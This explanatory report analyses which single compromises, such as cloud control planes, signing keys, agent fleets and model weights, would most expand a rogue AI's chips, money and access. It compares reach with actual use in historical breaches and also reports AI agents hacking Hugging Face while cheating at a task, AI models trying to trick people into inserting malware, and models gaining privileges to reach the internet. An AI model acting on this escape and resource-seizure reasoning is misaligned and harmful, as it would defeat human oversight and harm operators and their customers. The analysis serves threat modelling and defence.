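# Single compromises that could give a rogue AI outsized resources: cloud control planes, agent fleets, model hubs and frontier weights

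## What makes one break-in worth more than many small ones?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developer and operator did not intend, outside their effective control. What it could do would depend a good deal on how much hardware it could use, which accounts it could enter and how capable a model it was running. It could get more of each by breaking into other people's computers. Most break-ins yield little, perhaps one laptop or one mailbox. A few yield far more, because thousands of machines or users depend on one system and act on whatever comes from it. Such a system is a jackpot target, meaning that a single compromise multiplies the intruder's resources. The main candidates today are the management layers of clouds, fleets of AI agents that share a password or key, the public sites where people exchange AI models, and the files that contain the most capable models.

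### What a rogue AI would need

People disagree about what counts as a "rogue" AI. In its first report, in September 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI used the related phrase "loss of control" to mean a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that "rogue" did not fit even the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the OpenAI agent responsible was cheating at a task its testers had set. Woodward has a point about motive, but we can count what a break-in yields without settling why the system did it, because a seized chip does the same amount of work whatever the reason.

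An AI takeover is a much larger event than an AI going rogue. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a published set of lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, reserve the term for a situation in which AI systems are in charge on Earth and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. A system could go rogue on a handful of rented machines and never come near that level of control. Jackpot targets matter because compromising one might bring it closer to takeover.

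A rogue AI's most basic need is chips, because a model is only a file until hardware runs it. Running a large model to get outputs, called inference, takes specialised AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and more chips let more copies work at once. The AI can also use money to buy services and human help. Access means accounts and keys, and one often leads to the next. A better model gets more done with the same chips. Each of these resources can be converted into the others, at least roughly. For example, money buys or rents chips, a cloud account supplies chips without money, and chips run agents that can earn or steal.

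A rogue AI might try to get all this as an ordinary customer. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how far models could get that way in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It ran seven frontier models on RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep itself running without help. No model could do the whole job. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models did well at finding their way around computing providers' websites, setting up machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at a "Know Your Customer" check, the proof of identity that banks require.

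Newer models have replaced all seven, so those scores are better read as a lower bound for current systems. The identity check is a different kind of obstacle from a hard technical task. AISI took the failure there to mean that a model would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system unless a human helped. An intruder who takes over machines that somebody else already pays for doesn't have to pass that check.

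### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News reports use "rogue" and "escape" for several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. AI systems have already done the first two. Sourbut treats full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, but perhaps not far off.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes models under test at AISI that tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. Anything on the internet can in principle be broken into, and Sourbut notes that even machines kept off the network sometimes are. Society already lives with a very large number of small break-ins by human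 criminals. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable, because much of cyberdefence consists of finding and patching weaknesses at least as fast as attackers find them.

Breaking out means leaving the sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs or tests a system. Full escape usually means that a copy of the model itself would end up on hardware outside the developer's control and keep running there. A reply in the LessWrong thread *but have the weights left the server* argues that this is much harder than leaving a sandbox, and mentions controls on how much data can flow out. It cites incidents at Anthropic in which models gained extra privileges and reached the internet from the server that executed their commands, without hacking into other parts of the company. This is one commenter's argument, not a measurement,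 but it fits with how developers keep the model's files on different machines from the sandbox. Insider infiltration suggests a system that already has legitimate access inside an organisation and uses it for its own ends.

The value of a break-in depends partly on whether the AI has fully escaped or only broken out, meaning that it has left its sandbox but still runs on its developer's servers. An AI that has only broken out can seize chips elsewhere, but the developer can end the operation by switching off its own servers, unless the AI has already started something running on the seized chips. To do that, the AI needs a model to run there, either a copy of itself or one that anybody can download.

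### Systems that many others depend on

A cloud is a business that rents out computers in its data centres. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into separate virtual machines, so that several customers, or tenants, can share the hardware without seeing each other's work. The control plane manages the whole cloud: it creates, configures and deletes machines and controls who may use them. When a customer requests a machine, the control plane checks the customer's credential (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity), picks a server with spare capacity and instructs its hypervisor to start the machine.

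Because of that chain, the same effort can bring very different returns. An intruder in a virtual machine has only that machine, while one in the hypervisor is underneath every virtual machine on the server, and one in the control plane may be able to command every server it manages. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that rogue agents may next try to take over a GPU cloud, or "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI chips, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*.

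A chatbot produces text. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that an AI agent also gets a goal and tools for acting on the world, such as a web browser, the ability to run code, or credentials for outside services. It then works step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it". If a company gives a thousand agents the same credential, anyone who steals it gains the access it gives all of them. An agent fleet is a group of deployed agents that share a model, a credential, a gateway for their traffic, or a source of updates.

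Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without further permission from the developer. A model hub is a public site where people upload and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known.

One break-in can multiply an attacker's resources through authority or copying. An attacker who takes over a control plane or steals shared credentials gains authority over many machines at once. One file uploaded to a model hub can be copied to every user who downloads it, and one stolen weights file can run on as many chips as the thief can find. An operator can revoke an attacker's authority much more easily than it can recall copies.

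### Gradual growth and sudden jumps

Without one very large compromise, a rogue AI would have to grow step by step, using each gain to make the next. In the newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark describes a prototype computer virus that grows this way, the work of a team from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, the software company ServiceNow and Canada's Vector Institute. The virus uses AI models to compromise machines, then runs its model on their GPUs to work out how to infect more. Each infected computer with a suitable chip adds a little to the virus's capacity to infect others.

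Growth of this kind compounds. A foothold of S chips that doubles every D days reaches S × 2^(t/D) chips after t days. Now suppose that one break-in takes the intruder straight to J chips. Setting the expression equal to J and solving for t gives the time that gradual growth would have needed, which is the time that the jump saves:

time saved = D × log₂(J/S)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from 8 chips to 8,000 is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, so at 30 days per doubling, the jump saves about 300 days. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured a 30-day doubling time for a rogue AI.

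A large break-in saves the most time for an intruder that is small and growing slowly. The time saved depends far more on how fast the intruder would otherwise grow than on the size of the prize. With a doubling time of 10 days, the same jump to 8,000 chips saves 100 days, and with 90 days it saves 900. At the original doubling time of 30 days, a prize ten times larger, 80,000 chips, adds only about 100 days to the 300 already saved. An intruder that already had 4,000 chips would save a single doubling, 30 days, by reaching 8,000.

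The formula also assumes that gradual growth would have continued, but it might have stalled. Although a larger rogue population does more work, it is easier to notice and shut down. Even if online crime is hard to stop, it may be fairly easy to stop a rogue AI from buying chips with the proceeds. But a large population of capable agents would have more skilled labour than any human criminal organisation has had, and could use some of it to stay hidden. If growth did stall at, say, 500 chips, a jump to 8,000 would take the intruder to a size it could not otherwise reach, so the gain could not be measured in days saved.

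Many small break-ins also give defenders many chances to discover the operation. If each one carried an independent 1% risk of exposing the whole operation, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them unnoticed would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A single break-in at a company that manages 1,000 machines would be far more likely to go unnoticed, even with a 50% risk of discovery. The 1% is invented, and real risks are not independent, but some version of the effect appears wherever one discovery leads defenders to the others. Once the intruder is inside, however, scattered machines are harder to take back, because each of the thousand owners must notice the break-in and clean up, whereas a cloud operator can lock the intruder out of everything at once.

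### Reach, usable share and holding time

A headline figure for a large break-in is nearly always its reach, meaning everything that the compromise makes accessible in principle. The usable share is the fraction of the reach that the intruder can put to its own use. It may be small. Paying customers already occupy most of a busy cloud's chips, and an intruder that pushed them off would soon hear from the operator; some of the chips may also be unsuitable for the model that the intruder wants to run. The holding time is how long the intruder keeps the use of what it gained. It often ends with revocation, when the operator cancels the credential or access right so that it stops working. Multiplying the three gives the yield:

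yield = reach × usable share × holding time

If a break-in reaches 10,000 chips and the intruder can use 5% of them for 3 days, it yields 10,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 1,500 chip-days, a chip-day being one chip running for one day. An AI that quietly rents 50 chips and uses all of them for 60 days gets 3,000 chip-days, twice as much, with access to 1/200 as many chips. These numbers are illustrative, and modest changes reverse the result. The break-in would yield as much as the rental if the intruder lasted 6 days or could use 10% of the chips.

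Chip-days leave out some things that could matter to an intruder. Rented chips cost money, and somebody has to get past the provider's checks to rent them. The seized cloud also supplies 500 chips at once while it lasts, compared with 50 for the renter. For work that many agents could finish in three days, having more chips at once may matter more than the renter's larger total.

The time-saved formula should also account for the usable share. An intruder that reaches 8,000 chips but can use only 5% of them has gone from 8 usable chips to 400. That is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 doublings, and it saves roughly 170 days instead of 300. Losing the use of 95% of the chips therefore cuts the yield by 95% but the time saved by less than half. A short holding time reduces the benefit more. If the operator takes everything back after three days, the intruder returns to its 8 chips and loses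 the 170-day gain, unless it used those three days to get something that outlasts the access, such as money, further credentials or a better model.

Stolen weights are the extreme case because nobody can revoke a file that an intruder has already copied to its own storage. There is no obvious limit on how long the intruder can keep the copy, but it needs chips to run the model.

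## What did the largest single compromises of the past yield?

Investigators have studied several compromises of widely shared systems closely enough to compare what the intruders gained access to with what they used. Humans carried out all the attacks below, for spying, sabotage or money, and none of them wanted the computers for their processing power. The cases are therefore a better guide to how much of their access intruders use than to what a rogue AI would do with seized chips.

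### Login codes and website certificates

RSA, an American security company, makes SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code about once a minute. Each token computes its codes from a secret number called a seed, and a server with the same seed can check them. In March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID. It published few details, but security specialists generally assumed the intruders had taken seeds. RSA said some 30,000 companies and 40 million people used SecurID, according to IEEE Spectrum's *RSA tries to quell customer anger by offering new security tokens*. Those figures apparently covered only the physical tokens, and another 250 million people used a software version.

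The known use of the stolen information was tiny by comparison. In *Written Testimony* (2011) to a committee of the US House of Representatives, RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, said he knew of only one attack on another organisation that had used it, and that the attack had failed. RSA confirmed in an open letter, quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*, that the target was the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Lockheed said it detected the attack immediately and lost no customer or program data, according to Treasury & Risk's *RSA to replace security tokens after data breach* (2011).

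To get into an account with a stolen seed, a thief also needs to know whose token it belongs to and usually that person's PIN. But the seed stays useful until the customer replaces the token, and Lockheed took two weeks to replace 45,000 of them in an emergency. RSA's parent company took a charge of $66.3 million for the wider replacement programme, so the break-in cost RSA far more than anyone has shown the thieves gained. The evidence that they gained little comes from RSA and Lockheed, though, which both had reasons to play down the damage, and other companies might not have noticed if a spy had quietly broken in.

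A compromise the same year at DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, had an even wider potential reach. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. A browser accepts a site's certificate if an authority on the browser's built-in list has signed it. In general, any authority on the list could vouch for any site, so an intruder inside one of them could impersonate almost any website.

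*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the DigiNotar break-in for the Dutch government. The intruder entered the company's network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that sign certificates on 1 July, and made the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators found 531 false certificates and warned that there could be more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. They showed that the intruder or an accomplice had abused at least one, which covered Google's sites. Computers at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, had encountered that certificate. The investigators treat this count as a very rough guide to the number of people affected.

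A false certificate fools only people whose traffic the attacker can redirect. The investigators also concluded that the intruder specifically wanted to spy on Iranians, so it may have had little use for the ability to fool anyone else. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed the one for Google, which somebody posted publicly on 28 August. A change to DigiNotar's systems on 1 September effectively revoked the remaining false certificates, so none can have worked for more than 53 days.

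*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes almost two months of eavesdropping, while Hoogstraaten and colleagues date the large-scale attack to August. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, SecurityWeek reported, and the company went bankrupt. The removals permanently ended the power the intruder had gained through DigiNotar, but the intruder still had the emails and passwords already copied. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key that gave them comparable power over cloud email accounts.

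### Software updates and remote management

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, added malicious code to Orion updates released between March and June 2020. Customers installed the updates because they came from SolarWinds. The company told the US financial regulator in a filing that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 of them may have had the compromised version (Krebs on Security, 2020).

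SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update, although many news reports put the number of victims at 18,000. Some of the 18,000 had downloaded the update without installing it. Others had installed it on servers with no internet access, where the malicious code could not contact the attackers. Among the rest, a sample of network records suggested that only a very small proportion of the servers had communicated with the attackers. According to SecurityWeek, the US government counted roughly 100 companies and 9 federal agencies as targets. That is close to SolarWinds' estimate, although the company had an obvious interest in a low number.

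A hundred customers out of 18,000 is about 0.6%. The intruders probably kept the number this low at least partly by choice, because spying on a large organisation takes skilled work and every additional victim is another chance of discovery. A rogue AI that could run many copies of itself might not be short of skilled workers, but it would still have to worry about discovery. The restraint seems to have worked, since the intruders spied through the update unnoticed for almost nine months, according to iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*. They had been inside SolarWinds itself for longer. The company found evidence of access at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, so they got in by about January 2019, nearly two years before the discovery.

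The makers of NotPetya used the same kind of channel in June 2017 and showed no such restraint. They sent destructive software through the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. It spread by itself through company networks and soon reached firms far outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

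NotPetya was among the most expensive cyberattacks in history, but it yielded almost nothing that an intruder could have used to grow. It demanded a ransom, but victims could not recover their data by paying. Its makers gained almost no money and wrecked the computers they had taken over. Damage to victims is therefore a poor measure of what a rogue AI would gain.

In July 2021 a criminal group called REvil attacked businesses through Kaseya, whose software lets IT contractors manage their clients' computers remotely. Compromising this software can give an attacker access to many contractors, each of which may look after hundreds of small businesses. Kaseya said that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers and up to 1,500 of the roughly 800,000 to one million businesses its customers managed. REvil locked the victims' files and demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock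 all of them. About three weeks later Kaseya obtained such a key, which ended the group's hold over the remaining victims. Kaseya said it had paid no ransom.

### Money and silver

The thefts of money look different because the thieves wanted as much as they could take. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the central bank of Bangladesh used its access to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to order payments, to request nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped most of the payments, but the thieves got about $81 million, roughly 8% of what they requested, and moved much of it through casinos in the Philippines.

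Cryptocurrency exchanges hold large sums that a thief can move without going through a bank. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation called TraderTraitor. Fortune (2026) reported that the hackers had compromised the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform that Bybit relied on. Within days they had converted some of the money to bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses.

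The theft from Binance, the largest exchange, was about four times as large. On 29 October 2026 attackers took $6.34 billion, most of it within about 20 minutes (The National, *Gone in 20 minutes*, 2026). Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI again blamed TraderTraitor. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers had manipulated a system for approving transactions, so that money left an internet-connected wallet without passing the normal controls (The Korea Times, *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, 2026). They did not need to steal the wallet's keys, because Binance's own systems signed every transaction they wrote (Donnelly, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, 2026). An intruder in a cloud's control plane would be in a similar position, because the machines it controls would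 accept the intruder's commands as genuine.

Even this theft took only about 4% of Binance's assets, the smallest share in any exchange hack for which a share can be estimated, according to The Block's *Binance*. Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, digital tokens that follow the price of a currency such as the dollar and that their issuers can freeze. The two large issuers, Tether and Circle, began freezing within an hour, and the frozen total eventually reached about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what was stolen. By mid-November the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, according to Greig (2026), *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*.

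Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them. Donnelly estimated that the thieves held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze on the day after the theft. More than three weeks later, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The thieves may be able to keep that money indefinitely, but to spend it they have to get it past exchanges and investigators who are watching the addresses.

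In the seventeenth century Spain shipped silver from the Americas in guarded convoys. This protected the ships from pirates but put a large part of a year's silver within reach of any fleet that could beat the escort. In September 1628 Piet Hein, an admiral of the Dutch West India Company, trapped the convoy from Mexico in the Bay of Matanzas in Cuba. A warning had kept the South American convoy in port. Hein brought home about 11.5 million guilders. The company used the money to pay its shareholders a dividend of at least 50% and to help fund the Dutch siege of 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629 and its own invasion of Brazil in 1630.

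The company never captured another treasure fleet. Hein had depended on surprise, and afterwards Spain expected an attack. When Cornelis Jol, another of the company's admirals, attacked a convoy off Cuba in 1638, the escorts fought him off. The loot still changed the war, because the Dutch spent it on soldiers and ships before Spain could respond.

### How reach compares with use

| Case | Shared element | Reach | Known use | What the intruder kept | How long it lasted |
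|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure fleet, 1628 | Silver convoy | The Mexican convoy | Nearly all its treasure | About 11.5 million guilders | Permanently |
| RSA, 2011 | Secrets behind login tokens | 30,000 companies | One attack, which failed | The stolen data | Until customers replaced their tokens |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Authority to vouch for websites | Almost any website | At least one of 531 false certificates | Probably emails and passwords | At most 53 days |
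| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Access to a payment network | Nearly $1 billion requested | About $100 million sent | About $81 million | Days |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Updates to tax software | M.E.Doc's users and connected networks | Destruction on a very large scale | Almost nothing | Hours or days |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Updates to monitoring software | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 | Copied information | Almost nine months |
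| Kaseya, 2021 | Remote-management software | 800,000 to a million businesses | Up to 1,500 | Little known ransom income | About three weeks |
| Bybit, 2025 | An outside wallet platform | The platform's customers | One exchange | Most of $1.5 billion, before laundering costs | Open-ended |
| Binance, 2026 | System for approving withdrawals | Internet-connected wallets | $6.34 billion | About $3.5 billion unfrozen | 20 minutes of access; the money, open-ended |

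In most of the digital cases, the intruder used only a small part of its reach. The RSA thieves lacked other information they needed, the intruders at DigiNotar and SolarWinds seem to have wanted only certain victims, and at Bangladesh Bank other people stopped the payments. An intruder that wanted as many working machines as possible would have less reason to hold back, so the 0.6% from SolarWinds doesn't predict what share it could use. NotPetya is an exception, but destroying a computer is much easier than keeping it running for your own use without the owner noticing.

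Thieves also lose part of what they steal when they convert it. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told The Record that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. In 2021 hackers took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service that connects blockchains, and then returned almost all of it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. A rogue AI that seized chips could use them directly, without converting them.

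Defenders closed the particular opening in most of these cases, and although Hein succeeded only once, attackers often came back through another. The DigiNotar intruder left a signature that investigators had also found after a break-in at another certificate company, Comodo, a few months earlier. According to Barnhart, the group behind the Bangladesh theft later split into several, one of which is TraderTraitor. Donnelly says the exchange Bitget lost $387 million in the same way as Binance only five weeks before. Binance had also lost about 7,000 bitcoin, then worth $40 million, in 2019. A rogue AI that lost one seized system could likewise continue its campaign if it had learned how to enter the next.

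These cases cannot be used to estimate how likely a large compromise is to succeed, because they are famous mainly for having succeeded. Nobody keeps a full list of attempts on certificate authorities or update systems, and most of the failures never became news. One that did was the attempt to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool installed on a great many servers. An engineer noticed the backdoor in March 2024, before it had reached most of them. The table also omits intrusions that nobody has detected. The best-hidden intrusions probably last longest, so the table's holding times may understate how long a careful intruder could keep access.

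### Heavy tails

For a less selective picture, researchers use databases of reported breaches. Breach sizes in these databases have a heavy tail, meaning that very large breaches are rare but far more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. When losses are heavy-tailed, a few events can account for most of the total.

Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), studied how many people's personal data each breach exposed. They found that large breaches follow a power law:

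P(size ≥ x) ∝ x^(−b), with b about 0.7

Multiplying the size by ten therefore divides the probability by 10^0.7, or about five. A breach of at least 10 million records is about a fifth as likely as one of at least 1 million, and a breach of at least 100 million is about a twenty-fifth as likely. In theory, when the exponent b is below 1, the average never settles, because each new record-breaking event can pull it up again. In practice, breach sizes must have a ceiling, if only because the number of people is finite.

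Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest disagreed about the shape in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016). In a decade of reported American breaches, they found that sizes fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. That tail is also heavy, but it thins out faster at extreme sizes and has a finite average. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade. A heavy tail occasionally produces a new record even without an underlying trend, which could explain why people thought breaches were getting worse.

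The two curves can look much alike where there are plenty of data but differ a great deal at larger sizes, which are the ones that matter for jackpot targets. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) estimated the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and projected that this maximum would grow by half over five years. Before the end of 2016, Yahoo disclosed a breach of a billion accounts, and it later raised the figure to three billion. I would not put much weight on any claim about the largest possible compromise that is based on the largest one so far.

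Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs, in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), likewise found that they had to model extreme financial losses separately from everyday ones. Recent cryptocurrency thefts illustrate this but don't test it statistically. The analytics firm TRM Labs counted about $2.9 billion stolen in nearly 150 attacks in 2025, about half of it from Bybit. The 2026 Binance theft took more than twice as much as all earlier hacks that year combined, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

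Most of these studies measure what victims lost, which can be very different from what the intruder gained. A breach that exposes a hundred times as many records isn't necessarily worth a hundred times as much to a thief who can exploit only a few of them. Theft of money is the main exception, because the thief gets most of what the victim loses, at least until someone freezes it. With seized computing power, the intruder's gain could be close to the victim's loss or far from it, depending on how many of the chips the intruder can run and for how long.

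## What does control of a cloud's management layer give an intruder?

A cloud's management layer, or control plane, controls the machines beneath it. How many of the cloud's chips an intruder there could use depends on which part of the cloud it has entered and on commercial facts such as how many chips are idle.

### Four levels of access

The narrowest level of control is one customer's administrator account. An intruder with that account can read the customer's stored data, start and delete machines, and create more accounts. It cannot control anyone else's machines, and the customer gets the bill for any machines it starts.

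The cloud's identity system checks the identity of every customer's users. When a user logs in, it issues a token, a short piece of data that other services accept in place of a password, and signs it with a secret number called a signing key. The other services check only the signature, so anyone with a copy of the key can forge tokens for any user of the services that trust that key.

An intruder in the provider's own control plane could act on many customers' virtual machines at once, or start its own on idle servers without going through a customer's account. But a large cloud's control plane consists of many programs with different permissions, so an intruder that takes over one may not be able to control the others.

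An intruder that controls a server's hypervisor can pause or delete the virtual machines on that server, use its chips and usually read the machines' memory, unless the hardware encrypts it. The intruder controls only that server unless it can repeat the break-in elsewhere. Some GPU clouds rent out whole servers without a hypervisor.

### One customer's administrator account

In 2025 an intruder used a single stolen token to gain full administrator rights over a company's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud, in less than 72 hours. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) calls the intruder UNC6426 and does not name the company. An unknown group had hidden malicious code in Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a developer at the company received an update, the code used an AI tool already on the developer's computer to look for useful files, and it stole a token for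 GitHub, where the company kept its source code.

The token gave UNC6426 only indirect access to AWS. The company, like many others, updated its running services automatically from its source code, so its AWS account accepted instructions from its build system on GitHub. The build system could create new administrators, far more power than routine updates required, and UNC6426 used it to create one.

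UNC6426 then copied stored files, decrypted application keys, deleted production servers and databases, and made the company's private source code public. It did not use the company's computing power. The company noticed three days after the first compromise and quickly removed all unauthorised access, so the intruder probably had administrator rights for a day at most. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings*, a small company that stored source code for other firms, Code Spaces, closed after a similar attack in 2014, when an intruder in its AWS control panel deleted most of its customers' data.

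AWS's systems had worked as designed in the UNC6426 case, so the fixes were mostly up to customers. Google Cloud advises them to give build systems only the permissions they use, to require a second approval for the most powerful permissions, and to set an alert for when a build system creates an administrator. Google Cloud thinks the intruder would have been much slower or would have failed without the standing permission to create administrators.

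The size of the customer would matter a great deal to a rogue AI. Administrator access to a small online shop's account might give it control of a dozen ordinary servers, while the same access at an AI company might give it thousands of chips that the company has already paid for.

### Keys that work for many customers

In 2023 a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators link to the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it did not need anyone's password.

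The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, explains how two mistakes let one signing key open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a large outage. A separate flaw meant that Exchange Online accepted the consumer key's signature for organisations' accounts too. The key could also have worked for other Microsoft applications, and for outside ones that relied on Microsoft to check their users' identities.

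Storm-0558 used very little of this. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, but Microsoft believes the group chose its targets carefully to reduce the risk of discovery, much as the SolarWinds intruders did. Security researchers also link the group to the 2011 theft of SecurID data from RSA, which would mean it has been collecting secrets of this kind for well over a decade.

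The group was reading email by 15 May 2023. The State Department noticed something odd on 15 June, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion on its own. The State Department found it because it had paid extra for a more detailed log of who opened its mailboxes and had written its own alerts to search that log. Few other victims had bought the log. After nine months and 46 hypotheses, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

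The case shows why an identity key can matter more than machines. An intruder that seizes a server gets that server's chips and data, while a stolen signing key can be used from anywhere, against every account that accepts it, and the resulting commands look like those of legitimate users. However, one action can end most of this access. Storm-0558 switched to phishing almost as soon as Microsoft invalidated the key, which suggests that it had lost its access. Microsoft could also use the invalidated key to detect the intruders, because its own systems no longer signed with it and any new token with its signature had to come from them.

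By 3 July, Microsoft had corrected the flaw, replaced its other signing keys with new ones from safer systems and added monitoring. The Cyber Safety Review Board also compared Microsoft with its competitors, which had learned more from a wave of attacks in 2009. Google records as many of its tokens as possible when it issues them, so it can reject forged tokens even when their signatures are valid. Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys. AWS derives narrow signing keys from each user's credentials, and a signed request authorises only one action. One key stolen from Oracle or AWS would give a thief far less access than Storm-0558 gained. The Board recommended that all providers limit each key to one customer, replace keys often and stop charging for security logs.

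Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes a flaw with even wider reach, which he found in July 2025. It was in Entra ID, where Microsoft's business customers keep their directories, which list their users and what each may do. Microsoft's services use internal passes, called actor tokens, to act on a user's behalf. An old interface failed to check which customer a token came from, so Mollema could have acted as an administrator in almost any customer's directory. The exceptions were probably the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which have their own signing keys.

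This flaw exposed computing power as well as data, because a directory's top administrators can give themselves control of the customer's machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information needed to enter most of the world's Entra directories, but extrapolated this from individual steps tried only in test directories. Reading a directory would have left no trace in the customer's logs, though changes usually would have, including those an intruder would have to make before starting machines.

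Microsoft fixed the interface worldwide three days after Mollema reported the flaw, and in August it restricted the use of actor tokens on that interface to its own internal services. Nobody could cancel an actor token during its 24-hour lifetime, so an attacker who found the flaw first might have been harder to remove than Storm-0558. Microsoft found no sign of abuse, and in its public notice, CVE-2025-55241, it told customers that they did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek objected that the notice made an immense danger sound like a simple problem.

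### Inside a provider's own systems

Rackspace Spot was a cheap cloud service that auctioned computing capacity. Its customers ran their software in containers, packages that each hold a program and everything it needs to run. Kubernetes, a management program, started and stopped these containers across a group of machines called a cluster. On 17 November 2026, intruders used leaked credentials to enter Spot and had access from 00:20 to 22:00 UTC, according to Infobae's *Atacantes entraron a la nube de Rackspace con credenciales filtradas* (2026). Rackspace found out the next day, when a customer reported it.

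The intruders got in through a system for monitoring the service. Sirish Raghuram, a co-founder of Platform9, which developed Spot with Rackspace, said that they had entered it with a compromised credential and called this a critical mistake by the developers (IT Masters Mag's *Rackspace cierra Spot Cloud tras brecha de seguridad* quotes the statement). From there they could pose as legitimate users at several customer organisations, so breaking into the provider gave them a collection of customer-level accounts.

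The intruders started containers in Rackspace customers' clusters, so for part of a day they ran programs on machines that other people paid for. Nobody has said publicly what those programs did. The customers' stored passwords and keys may have been worth more than the use of the machines. Rackspace warned that the intruders could have read any of them in an affected user's clusters, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026). Some of those keys may have opened databases and accounts at other companies, and Rackspace could not cancel those keys. Rackspace has not disclosed how many customers the intruders reached.

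Rackspace cancelled the affected tokens, deleted the intruders' containers, replaced its own keys and strengthened its monitoring. It also cut off all access to the management system during the cleanup, and did not fully restore the service until 21 November. Three days later it announced that it would permanently close Spot on 8 December and end any work still running there. It has not explained the decision. Closing a low-cost sideline after a break-in may be cheaper than rebuilding it, but a provider whose whole business is one cloud does not have that option.

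Acquia, which hosts websites, had a similar problem that week. It detected intruders on 21 November and warned customers that any credential stored in its systems was at risk, according to DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026). Acquia took its management tools offline to replace credentials, but its customers' websites kept running, just as existing work on Rackspace Spot continued during that service's outage.

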